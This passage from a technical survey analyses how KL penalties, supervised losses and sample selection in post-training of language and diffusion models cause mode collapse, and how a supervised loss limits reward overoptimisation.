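If the reference model produces two outputs equally often, their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, and $\beta = 0.01$, the target makes the higher-scoring output $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor is about $10^{43}$. The target therefore almost eliminates the lower-scoring output, even though a gap of 0.1 may be no larger than the reward model's error or may reflect a bias towards longer answers.

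*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the target gives some probability to every output that the reference model can produce. That probability is never zero, but it can be too small to matter. At $\beta = 0.01$ the lower-scoring output has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the chance of seeing it in a thousand samples is under 5 per cent.

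When two outputs have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them. This is usual with checkable answers, where every correct solution scores 1. If the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, so does the target, at every value of $\beta$. Weakening the penalty therefore neither increases nor reduces the reference model's bias towards the more common method.

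The two effects can also work against each other, when the output with the higher reward is the one that the reference model produces less often. The target then gives both outputs the same probability only if

$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\big]$$

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One group of good outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. By the formula, the two groups balance at $\beta = 0.25/1.9$, or about 0.13, and the trained model's preference switched from the first group to the second between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. A single $\beta$ can balance one such pair, but it will not balance all the good outputs for a real prompt, which have many different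 rewards and probabilities. MARA, a method from the same researchers, uses the same condition to correct the reward of each good output separately.

### The target under a forward KL penalty

The only part of the forward KL that training can change is the supervised loss on the reference model's samples. With a forward KL penalty, the problem is therefore to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \beta \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log \pi(y) \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

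At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must therefore be the same number $\Lambda$ for every output:

$$r(y) + \beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = \Lambda$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ and writing $c = \Lambda/\beta$ gives the target

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c - r(y)/\beta}$$

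There is no general formula for $c$, but exactly one value above $r_{\max}/\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof by GX-Chen and colleagues assumes that rewards are finite and that the reference model can produce at least one output with the highest reward.

Suppose outputs A and B are correct, C is wrong, and $\beta = 0.1$. The reverse KL multiplies the probabilities of A and B by $e^{10}$ before rescaling. For the forward KL, $c$ must satisfy $0.9/(c-10) + 0.1/c = 1$, so $c \approx 10.91$.

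| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Target with reverse KL | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Target with forward KL | 0.661 | 0.330 | 0.009 |

Both targets make A exactly twice as likely as B, as the reference model does. They differ mainly in the probability of the wrong answer, C, which is about 0.000005 under the reverse KL and 0.009 under the forward KL, nearly 2,000 times as much.

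The same derivation applies to a supervised loss on samples from any fixed distribution $q$. With supervised weight $\alpha$, the target is $q(y)/(c - r(y)/\alpha)$, so outputs with equal rewards have probabilities in the same ratio as in $q$. Supervised samples containing A and B in equal numbers would therefore correct the reference model's preference for A.

### Whether the forward KL preserves modes

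Many papers conclude from the labels "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" that supervised training preserves variety while reinforcement learning destroys it. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, treat it as settled fact that supervised fine-tuning is mode-covering and reinforcement learning is mode-seeking. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe that choice as a neglected key to mitigating the loss of diversity.

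GX-Chen and colleagues object that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks will sit on one peak under the reverse KL and stretch over both under the forward KL. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks will match them under either divergence. A large neural network is closer to the flexible case, so the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the KL.

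They also point out that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward objective differs from fitting a model to a target by minimising the forward KL, which would mean supervised training on samples from the target. They prove that the gradient of the penalised objective does not match that of a forward KL to any fixed distribution, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. With a reverse KL penalty, the gradient is exactly that of a reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

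*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also considers a model with one mode for old knowledge and another for a new task. Supervised training on the new task can pull probability away from the old mode, while reinforcement learning moves the new mode and leaves the old one in place. Supervised training that covers the modes of its samples therefore does not protect modes missing from those samples.

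The common claim is partly right. In the earlier example of two equally likely outputs with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and $\beta = 0.01$, the forward KL target gives them probabilities of 0.952 and 0.048, a ratio of 20, compared with 22,000 under the reverse KL. Because $c$ is never more than $r_{\max}/\beta + 1$, the forward KL target gives every output at least a fraction $\beta/(\beta+g)$ of its reference probability, where $g$ is the gap between its reward and the highest one. As $\beta$ falls, this fraction shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$, whereas under the reverse KL an output's probability relative to the best one shrinks exponentially in $1/\beta$. The forward KL therefore protects outputs with slightly lower rewards, but it also retains bad outputs such as C and does not balance outputs with equal rewards.

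If $\beta$ is small enough, neither penalty prevents the output from narrowing. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove this in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* for what they call strategies, groups of solutions that training tends to reinforce together. When the gap between the best and second-best reward is large enough relative to $\beta$, the target puts nearly all its probability on one strategy, whether the penalty is a KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. The theorem assumes that each strategy has a fixed reward and that the reference model gives every strategy some probability. The penalties still differ in strength. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, putting 99 per cent of the probability on the better one takes a reward gap of $4.6\beta$ with the reverse KL and $49.5\beta$ with the forward KL.

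The forward KL, however, can protect less well against reward hacking than the reverse KL. Suppose the example with A, B and C has a fourth output, D, which the reference model produces once in a million samples and a faulty reward model gives a reward of 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reverse KL target gives D a probability of about 2 per cent, and the forward KL target gives it about 90 per cent. The forward KL mainly penalises the loss of what the reference model does often, and D's higher reward can outweigh that penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this can happen even if the reference model never produces the new output. Raising $\beta$ to 1 reduces D's share under the forward KL to about 5 per cent. A supervised loss on reference samples therefore needs a large weight, or a second safeguard such as InstructGPT's reverse KL penalty, to keep the model away from outputs like D.

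GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to give a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the untuned model already preferred. The target keeps the untuned model's ratio between 1 and 2, so unless that ratio was already extreme, something in the training process must have added to the collapse.

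### Expected reward without a penalty

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest what that process might be. They study a model that maximises the average reward with no penalty. In their simplified setting there is a fixed list of possible outcomes, each with an adjustable score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, without sampling noise. If $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$, its reward minus the current average reward, then

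$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The probability $p_i$ appears on the right because training reinforces an outcome more often when the model produces it more often. Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, but as long as that advantage is positive, the more common one has the larger product of probability and advantage, so its probability grows faster.

In the example with A, B and C, the ratio of A to B starts at 2. In the numerical solution, it is about 4 by the time C has fallen to 1 per cent, and about 10 when C is at 0.1 per cent. The target under either KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 2. The drift slows as C disappears, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages of A and B approach zero. If every outcome had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

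The theorem of Sinha and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimiser, exploration method or regularisation. A KL penalty adds a term to the equation that pulls the probabilities back towards the reference model, so the result does not carry over directly to penalised training. The result also depends on how training adjusts the probabilities. The paper's abstract describes a different law, in which the logarithm of the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes in proportion to their difference in reward. Under that law, the ratio would not change for equally good outcomes.

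The proposed remedy divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's share of the sampled group. Common outcomes then lose their advantage, and a distribution proportional to reward becomes a stable point of training. On three reasoning tasks with several valid answers each, the tuned model produced 44, 90 and 61 per cent of the valid answers with this remedy, compared with 16, 32 and 10 per cent with GRPO.

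Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion for multi-step reasoning. They represent a solution as a path through a tree of common and rare steps. They prove that, with enough training, the probability of rare but valid paths falls towards zero under PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty, under REINFORCE (a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm), and under RAFT (supervised training on the model's own correct samples). The model can then no longer solve problems that require a rare path.

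The proof assumes exact gradients and a very simple network, and the number of updates in the bound grows exponentially with the length of the path. It also assumes that a rare path is correct on fewer problems than a common one, so their average rewards differ. For RAFT, the gradient in the proof accounts for how each update changes which samples the model will draw, whereas in practice ordinary supervised training treats the samples as fixed. Bu and colleagues warn against applying the result directly to large models.

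### Supervised training on selected samples

Supervised training on a model's best outputs uses no reward in its loss, but the selection of samples has much the same effect. With unlimited samples and a flexible enough model, minimising the supervised loss reproduces the distribution of the samples. The target therefore depends on which outputs the selection keeps. If $a(y)$ is the average chance that the selection rule accepts output $y$, the accepted samples have the distribution

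$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,a(y')}$$

This has the same form as the reverse KL target, with $a(y)$ in place of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, build on this equivalence in GRAFT, a framework that covers many kinds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They show that the accepted samples follow exactly the distribution that is optimal for KL-penalised reward training with the reshaped reward $\beta \log a(y)$. This is especially useful for diffusion models, where computing the KL divergence between distributions of finished images is impractical. The result assumes that samples are drawn independently from the reference model and that the acceptance rule favours higher rewards. It applies to the tuned model only if that model accurately learns the distribution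 of accepted samples.

The narrowing then depends on the selection rule:

| Selection rule | Chance of acceptance $a(y)$ | Effect on two good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct output | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | Their ratio stays the same |
| Accept at random, favouring high rewards | $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$ | Their ratio changes exactly as under a reverse KL penalty |
| Keep the best of $n$ | $F(r(y))^{n-1}$ | The higher-scoring output gains, however small its lead |
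| Keep one copy of each correct output | 1 divided by the number of copies | Their ratio moves towards 1 |

Here $F(r)$ is the share of the reference model's outputs with a reward of at most $r$, and the best-of-$n$ formula assumes that ties are rare.

Filtering by correctness is the mildest rule that uses the reward. In the example with A, B and C, it removes C and leaves A and B with probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333. The reverse KL target approaches the same distribution as $\beta$ approaches zero. Keeping only one copy of each correct output also restores balance among the correct outputs. Anil and colleagues use this method to avoid mode collapse in a model that designs molecules. It requires recognising when two samples are the same, which is easier for molecules than for essays.

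Best-of-$n$ selection narrows the output much more. Suppose A and B are equally likely and A scores slightly higher. In best-of-4, B is selected only if all four draws are B, which has probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. Training on the selected samples therefore cuts B's probability from 0.5 to 0.0625. The size of the reward gap makes no difference, so rewards of 0.999 and 1.0 have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 1. A second round with the new probabilities cuts B's probability to $(1/16)^4$, or about 0.000015. Two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16, since the second round picks the best of four samples that were each the best of four.

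The preferred responses in a preference dataset are also narrower than the reference model's output, but the effect is milder. Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, and people compare two independent samples from it. If they always prefer A to B, the preferred responses contain A three times as often as B, since B is preferred only when both samples are B. If they choose A in 60 per cent of mixed pairs, the preferred responses are 55 per cent A and 45 per cent B. A supervised loss on these responses then imitates a distribution only moderately narrower than the reference model's. The calculation does not hold when the responses come from other models or human writers, because these may include outputs that the reference model rarely produces.

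### Small samples

Filtering by correctness leaves the ratios unchanged only on average, because a small sample can miss a kind of output, as *RefMix* describes for image models. A kind of correct solution with probability 0.05 is absent from eight draws 66 per cent of the time. When it does appear, it makes up at least one eighth of the sample, two and a half times its true share. These errors average out over many draws, and some cancel within a single round of training because the network shares its weights across prompts.

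They do not cancel if the model repeatedly trains on its own samples. If the model exactly reproduced the $N$ samples kept for a prompt in each round, the chance that two of its outputs differ would be multiplied on average by $1 - 1/N$ per round. With eight kept samples, it would fall by an average of one eighth per round, even if the selection favoured no correct output over another. This is closer to a worst case, because a real network does not copy its samples exactly, and what it learns from other prompts can preserve kinds of output missing from the kept samples.

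Graded rewards, small samples and repetition therefore have separate effects. The table shows the probability that two samples from the model differ, when the model starts with two correct outputs that each have a probability of 0.5. Where the result depends on chance, the value is an average over many runs.

| Selection in each round | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
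| Keep correct outputs, unlimited samples | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Keep correct outputs, eight kept samples | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.383 |
| Best of 4 with A slightly ahead, unlimited samples | 0.500 | 0.117 | 0.00003 |

Graded rewards narrow the output fastest, and always in favour of the higher-scoring output. Small samples narrow it more slowly and can favour either output. Repeating the training does not reduce diversity when the rewards are equal and the samples unlimited, but otherwise it narrows the output further.

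### Repeated training on a model's own samples

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop based on image services that offer several pictures for a prompt and let the user choose one. The model produces $K$ samples, a person chooses one with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward of output $y$, and the next version of the model trains only on the chosen samples. For large $K$, each round approximately multiplies the probability of every output by $e^{r(y)}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After $t$ rounds the distribution is therefore approximately proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model.

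This is the reverse KL target with $\beta = 1/t$, so repeated selection acts like a KL penalty that weakens with every round, even when the settings stay fixed. If two outputs start equally likely and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the first is 22,000 times as likely as the second after 100 rounds.

A person who chooses in this way narrows the output much less per round than a rule that always takes the highest reward. With $K = 4$ and the same two outputs, one round lowers the probability of the worse one from 0.5 to 0.48, whereas strict best-of-4 lowers it to 0.06. But over many rounds the result is similar. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a model that produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in their original relative proportions. The proof assumes that each new model learns the selected distribution perfectly, that rewards have an upper limit, and that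 the initial model has a positive chance of producing an output that reaches that limit.

*Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pattern when training uses every sample but gives better ones more weight. It trains flow-matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models, and multiplies each sample's supervised loss by a weight $w$ proportional to its reward. On a fixed dataset with distribution $q$, the target distribution is proportional to $w(y)\,q(y)$, so the weight is applied only once. If the model instead generates new training samples in every round, the distribution after $N$ rounds is proportional to $w(y)^N q(y)$. If two outputs start out equally likely and have weights of 1.0 and 0.9, the first is more than 22,000 times as likely as the second after about 95 rounds.

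If all weights are positive, learning is perfect in each round and a single output has the highest weight, the model eventually produces only that output. To prevent this collapse, Fan and colleagues penalise the Wasserstein-2 distance between the fine-tuned model's distribution and the original model's. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

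Repetition has a different effect when the model also supplies the reward. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening as any process that shifts a base model towards responses it is more certain about, as measured by a reward the model computes itself. One way to do this is supervised training on the model's own highest-scoring responses, which teaches it to produce directly what it would otherwise have to search for at every prompt. The paper's case for self-improvement depends on the model's certainty being related to quality. The paper says this can't be known in advance, but takes the success of earlier self-training methods as strong evidence that it is often true.

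Self-reward removes the protection that equal rewards otherwise give to rarer outputs. If the reward is the logarithm of the base model's own probability, the more common of two equally good outputs gets a higher reward. The reverse KL target is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+1/\beta}$, so a 2 to 1 ratio between their probabilities becomes 4 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and about 2,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. This helps when the common answer is right and the others are wrong, but it suppresses the rarer of two good answers just as strongly.

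Samples from outside the loop can stop the narrowing. Ferbach and colleagues also study training each new model on a mixture of selected samples and samples from a fixed reference distribution, which can be real data or the initial model. If the reference samples make up half of the mixture, every output keeps at least half of its reference probability in every later round. In the best-of-4 example, B's probability then settles at about 0.25 instead of vanishing. The average value of $e^{r}$ still ends up higher than at the start, by an amount that depends on how much the rewards vary. But the mixture also preserves bad outputs, so in the example with A, B and C, the wrong answer C would keep a probability of at least 0.05.

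*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested such loops on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. When the model trained only on samples selected by preference, it produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest reward. Mixing in real photographs brought its output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to counteract deliberate manipulation of the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model's output. Its analysis still finds that diversity is at risk of collapse and that real data has a stabilising effect, and it optimises which real data to mix in and how much.

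## Theory: why a supervised loss can limit reward hacking

The targets in the previous section assume that the reward is correct, but a learned reward model makes errors. For language models, Liu, Lu and colleagues show that guarding against these errors leads to adding a supervised loss to the preference loss. Ye and colleagues derive a similar combination for diffusion models in a different way. The formulas again omit the prompt $x$.

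### From a worst-case reward to a supervised loss

Many different reward models can fit the same $N$ comparisons. They largely agree about the responses in the data and can disagree widely about the rest. Ordinary training takes the best-fitting reward model and moves towards whatever it scores highest, which may be a response it overrates by accident. Liu and colleagues instead look for the language model that does best under the least favourable reward model that still fits the data reasonably well:

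$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q}[r(y')] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}_D(r)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ is the average of $-\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$ over the comparisons, which is small when the reward model predicts people's choices well, and $\eta$ sets how much the worst case counts relative to this fit. The minimisation lowers the reward of whatever $\pi$ produces. Lowering the reward of a preferred response raises $\mathcal{L}_D$, but lowering the reward of a response that nobody compared leaves it unchanged. A language model that relies on such responses therefore gets a low reward in the worst case.

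Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves $\mathcal{L}_D$ unchanged. The baseline distribution $q$ is included so that subtracting its average reward cancels any such constant. The supervised samples will come from $q$.

The derivation first exchanges the maximum and the minimum, which is valid under conditions discussed below. The inner problem is then to find the best language model for a given reward, with a reverse KL penalty. Its solution is the target from the previous section, $\pi_r(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z_r$, and its value is $\beta\log Z_r$. What remains is

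$$\min_r\ \Big\{\eta\big(\beta\log Z_r - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q}[r(y')]\big) + \mathcal{L}_D(r)\Big\}$$

Solving the formula for $\pi_r$ for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z_r$. With this in place of $r(y')$, the two terms in $Z_r$ cancel:

$$\beta\log Z_r - \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(y')] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log\pi_r(y')] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')]$$

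Training cannot change the last term, so it drops out. Only differences between rewards appear in $\mathcal{L}_D$, so $Z_r$ cancels there as well, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ turns into the DPO loss. Writing the result in terms of the language model's own weights gives

$$\min_\theta\ \Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]\Big\}$$

The second term is a supervised loss on samples from $q$, with weight $\alpha=\eta\beta$. It replaces the search for a worst-case reward model. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). When $q$ is the distribution of preferred responses, this loss adds no computation because DPO already calculates their log-probabilities.

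### What the guarantee requires

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a language model $\pi$, and $\hat\pi$ the model that solves the worst-case problem. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $C_\pi$ measures how well the data covers $\pi$, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the set of reward models and the confidence required. The bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

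The bound holds against any model $\pi$ that the data covers. Coverage means that a reward model which is nearly right about the reward differences in the dataset must also be nearly right about the average reward difference between $\pi$ and $q$. If some reward model fits every comparison perfectly and is still wrong about that average, $C_\pi$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The data must therefore cover $q$ as well, which is why Liu and colleagues suggest using the preferred responses as $q$. Because the method plans for the worst case, the data does not have to cover every model that training might produce.

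In the theorem, $\eta$ and $\beta$ both shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, apart from a slowly growing factor in $\eta$. The supervised weight $\eta\beta$ therefore shrinks roughly as $1/N$, which makes sense because more comparisons leave less uncertainty to guard against. Liu and colleagues, however, set $\eta$ to 0.005 in their experiments after comparing trained models on test data.

The theorem shows what the error depends on and how fast it shrinks, but its bound is too loose to show how large the error is in a real model. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 5 and there are 60,000 comparisons, about as many as there are prompts in one of the paper's training sets. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is above 90 even with perfect coverage and the simplest possible set of reward models, although the true error can never exceed 5. Bringing the bound below 5 would take more than 22 million comparisons.

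The set of reward models must also contain the true reward and, for the exchange of maximum and minimum, must roughly speaking be closed under averaging. Suppose only two reward models fit the data. One gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. Ignoring the KL penalty, a language model that produces A and B equally often has an average reward of 0.5 under either reward model, which is the best possible worst case. If the reward model is chosen first, the best language model instead produces only A or only B, for a reward of 1. Adding the average of the two reward models, which gives both outputs 0.5, makes the value 0.5 in both orders. A small KL penalty towards an evenly split reference model then selects the equal mixture.

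Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object that large language models do not satisfy this convexity condition. If a network can express two rewards through its probabilities, it may not be able to express their average. They show that without convexity the combined loss no longer has a guarantee that depends only on how well the data covers $\pi$, and they conclude that DPO with a supervised loss is not enough to mitigate overoptimisation. This is a worst-case result, so it removes the general guarantee but does not show that the method fails on ordinary preference data.

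Their alternative, χPO, changes the penalty instead of adding a supervised loss. It combines the KL with the χ² divergence. The χ² divergence grows with the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, whereas the KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm. If tuning raises an output's probability from one in a million to 2 per cent, the ratio is 20,000 but its logarithm is only about 10. The χ² divergence therefore penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily than the KL does.

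The argument for a supervised loss also depends on the data being fixed. If training can collect new comparisons, an uncertain response may be worth trying, because people can then judge it. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) uses pessimism for fixed data and optimism for data collected during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the method's added term pushes the model towards a chosen baseline when the data is fixed and away from it when training collects new data. Huang and colleagues note that an optimistic method that reverses the sign of the supervised term has guarantees without the convexity condition. The theory therefore does not support adding the same supervised loss to every kind of preference training.

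### Three responses and one comparison

Liu and colleagues illustrate the protection with three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a single comparison in which *a* beats *b*. The reference model produces *a* and *b* equally often, so the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. The probability of *c* does not appear in this loss, which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $\pi(b)=0$ and $\pi(a)$ is positive.

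| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| One of many optima of DPO alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DPO with a supervised loss on *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO with a supervised loss on reference samples | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The DPO optimum in the third row is worse than the reference model because it puts half the probability on *c*, the worst response. Adding $-\alpha\log\pi(a)$ rules this out, since the combined loss has its minimum only at $\pi(a)=1$. The minimum is the same for any positive $\alpha$, however small, because $\pi(a)=1$ minimizes both terms.

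Pushing $\pi(a)$ to 1 protects against reward hacking, but it also removes every other response, whatever its quality, because probabilities sum to 1. The data contains no evidence that *c* is bad. If the true reward of *c* were 1 instead of 0, the dataset, the loss and the trained model would not change, and the model would have lost a response as good as *a*.

The last row uses samples from the reference model, with $\alpha=\beta=1$. Here *c* keeps exactly its reference probability, as it does at every positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of $\pi(a)$ to $\pi(b)$, so it can move probability between those two but doesn't affect their total. The supervised loss alone determines how probability is split between the pair and *c*, and it is lowest when that split matches the supervised samples. The same argument works for any number of responses to one prompt,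 provided the model can represent every distribution. Each response outside the comparisons ends up with its share of the supervised samples, which is zero if those samples are preferred responses and its reference probability if they come from the reference model.

The DPO loss permits the outcome in this example, but training does not necessarily lead to it. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent from the reference model would raise the score of *a*, lower that of *b* and leave that of *c* unchanged, so the probability of *c* would fall. For the probability of *c* to rise, the responses have to share weights, as they do in a neural network.

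Suppose *b*, *a* and *c* are one, two and three sentences long, and training can change only how strongly the model prefers longer responses. The comparison favours the longer response, so the DPO loss keeps falling as this preference grows, and the probability of *c* approaches 1. A supervised loss on *a* stops this, because too strong a preference for length makes *a* less likely. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, training ends with probabilities of 0.49 for *a*, 0.14 for *b* and 0.37 for *c*. The average true reward is then 0.56, still below the reference model's 0.675. The theorem does not cover this case, because a reward based only on length cannot match the true rewards.

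Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to produce random integers from a given interval. In the training data, the preferred groups of numbers were spread evenly over the interval and the rejected groups were uneven. Without a supervised loss, the model tended to produce numbers outside the interval.

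### Why a stronger KL penalty does not do the same

DPO derives from an objective that already has a KL penalty, so it may seem that raising $\beta$ should give the same protection. The gradient shows why it does not. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-w\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

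where $s_\theta$ is again the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's. Both $\beta$ and the reference model affect only the positive number $w$. They can make the step longer or shorter, but each step still raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one with equal weight. A supervised loss on the preferred response changes the gradient to

$$-(w+\alpha)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w) + w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)$$

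This points in a different direction, with more weight on raising the preferred response.

The preferred response's relative weight grows during training. With $\beta=0.1$, $w$ starts at 0.05. If $\alpha$ is also 0.05, the preferred response starts with twice the weight of the rejected one. When the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 50, $w$ is about 0.0007, and the update is almost pure imitation of the preferred response. The supervised loss can therefore keep concentrating probability on the preferred response long after the model has learned the preference.

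Liu and colleagues' argument applies to one pair at a time. Over a whole batch, $\beta$ also changes how much each pair counts relative to the others, which can change the direction of the combined gradient. That gradient still contains only differences between preferred and rejected responses, while the supervised loss adds a term for the preferred responses alone.

### The supervised loss as a constraint

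Wang and colleagues give another reading of the added term. Suppose the aim is to minimise the DPO loss while keeping the preferred responses at least as likely as some threshold $\kappa$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) \qquad \text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\big]\ge\kappa$$

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add a penalty for violating it, multiplied by a number $\alpha$, which gives

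$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w)] + \kappa\big)$$

Since $\kappa$ is a constant, this has the same gradient as DPO with a supervised loss. In this reading, DPO widens the gap between the two responses, and the supervised loss keeps the preferred one likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise says the supervised loss keeps preferred text likely in absolute terms, not only relative to the rejected text.

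The absolute level matters most when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose it makes $y_l$ 100 times as likely as $y_w$, the reward gap is 0.4 and $\beta=0.1$. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the ratio of $y_w$ to $y_l$ by $e^{4}$, or about 55, which still leaves $y_l$ 1.8 times as likely. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the model continues to prefer the wrong response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that this happens whenever the reference model's bias is large enough relative to the reward gap divided by $\beta$. The formula linking reward and optimum holds for any reference model, and reinforcement learning has the same optimum, which also prefers $y_l$. Their conclusion that DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning then have different objectives is therefore too strong, but their result does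 show that a low DPO loss does not guarantee the right preference. A supervised loss on $y_w$ helps because it does not depend on the reference model.

A true constraint would have no further effect once the preferred response is likely enough, whereas the usual supervised loss with a fixed weight keeps raising that response's probability. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, requiring $\pi(a)\ge 0.9$ limits *c* to at most 0.10 without forcing $\pi(a)$ to 1. The threshold has to be high, because requiring only that *a* stay as likely as under the reference model, at 0.45, would permit the bad solution in which *c* has a probability of 0.50.

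### A penalty on given samples for diffusion models

Ye and colleagues begin with a weakness in how reinforcement learning for diffusion models computes the reverse KL penalty. The tuned model generates an image or video in many denoising steps. At each step, the penalty measures the squared difference between the tuned model's noise estimate, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$, and the reference model's, $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)$, on a noisy sample $x_t$ that the tuned model produced. As training for higher reward moves the model towards unusual outputs, these samples become unlike anything in the reference model's training data. The reference model's estimates are unreliable on such samples, so matching them does not ensure that the output looks realistic. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large shift over the whole process.

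To test this, Ye and colleagues trained the video model Cosmos2.5 with a strong KL penalty ($\beta=0.1$). The KL levelled off midway through training, but unrealistic noise textures still appeared in the videos later. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because even an exactly computed reverse KL can level off at a value that allows some hacking.

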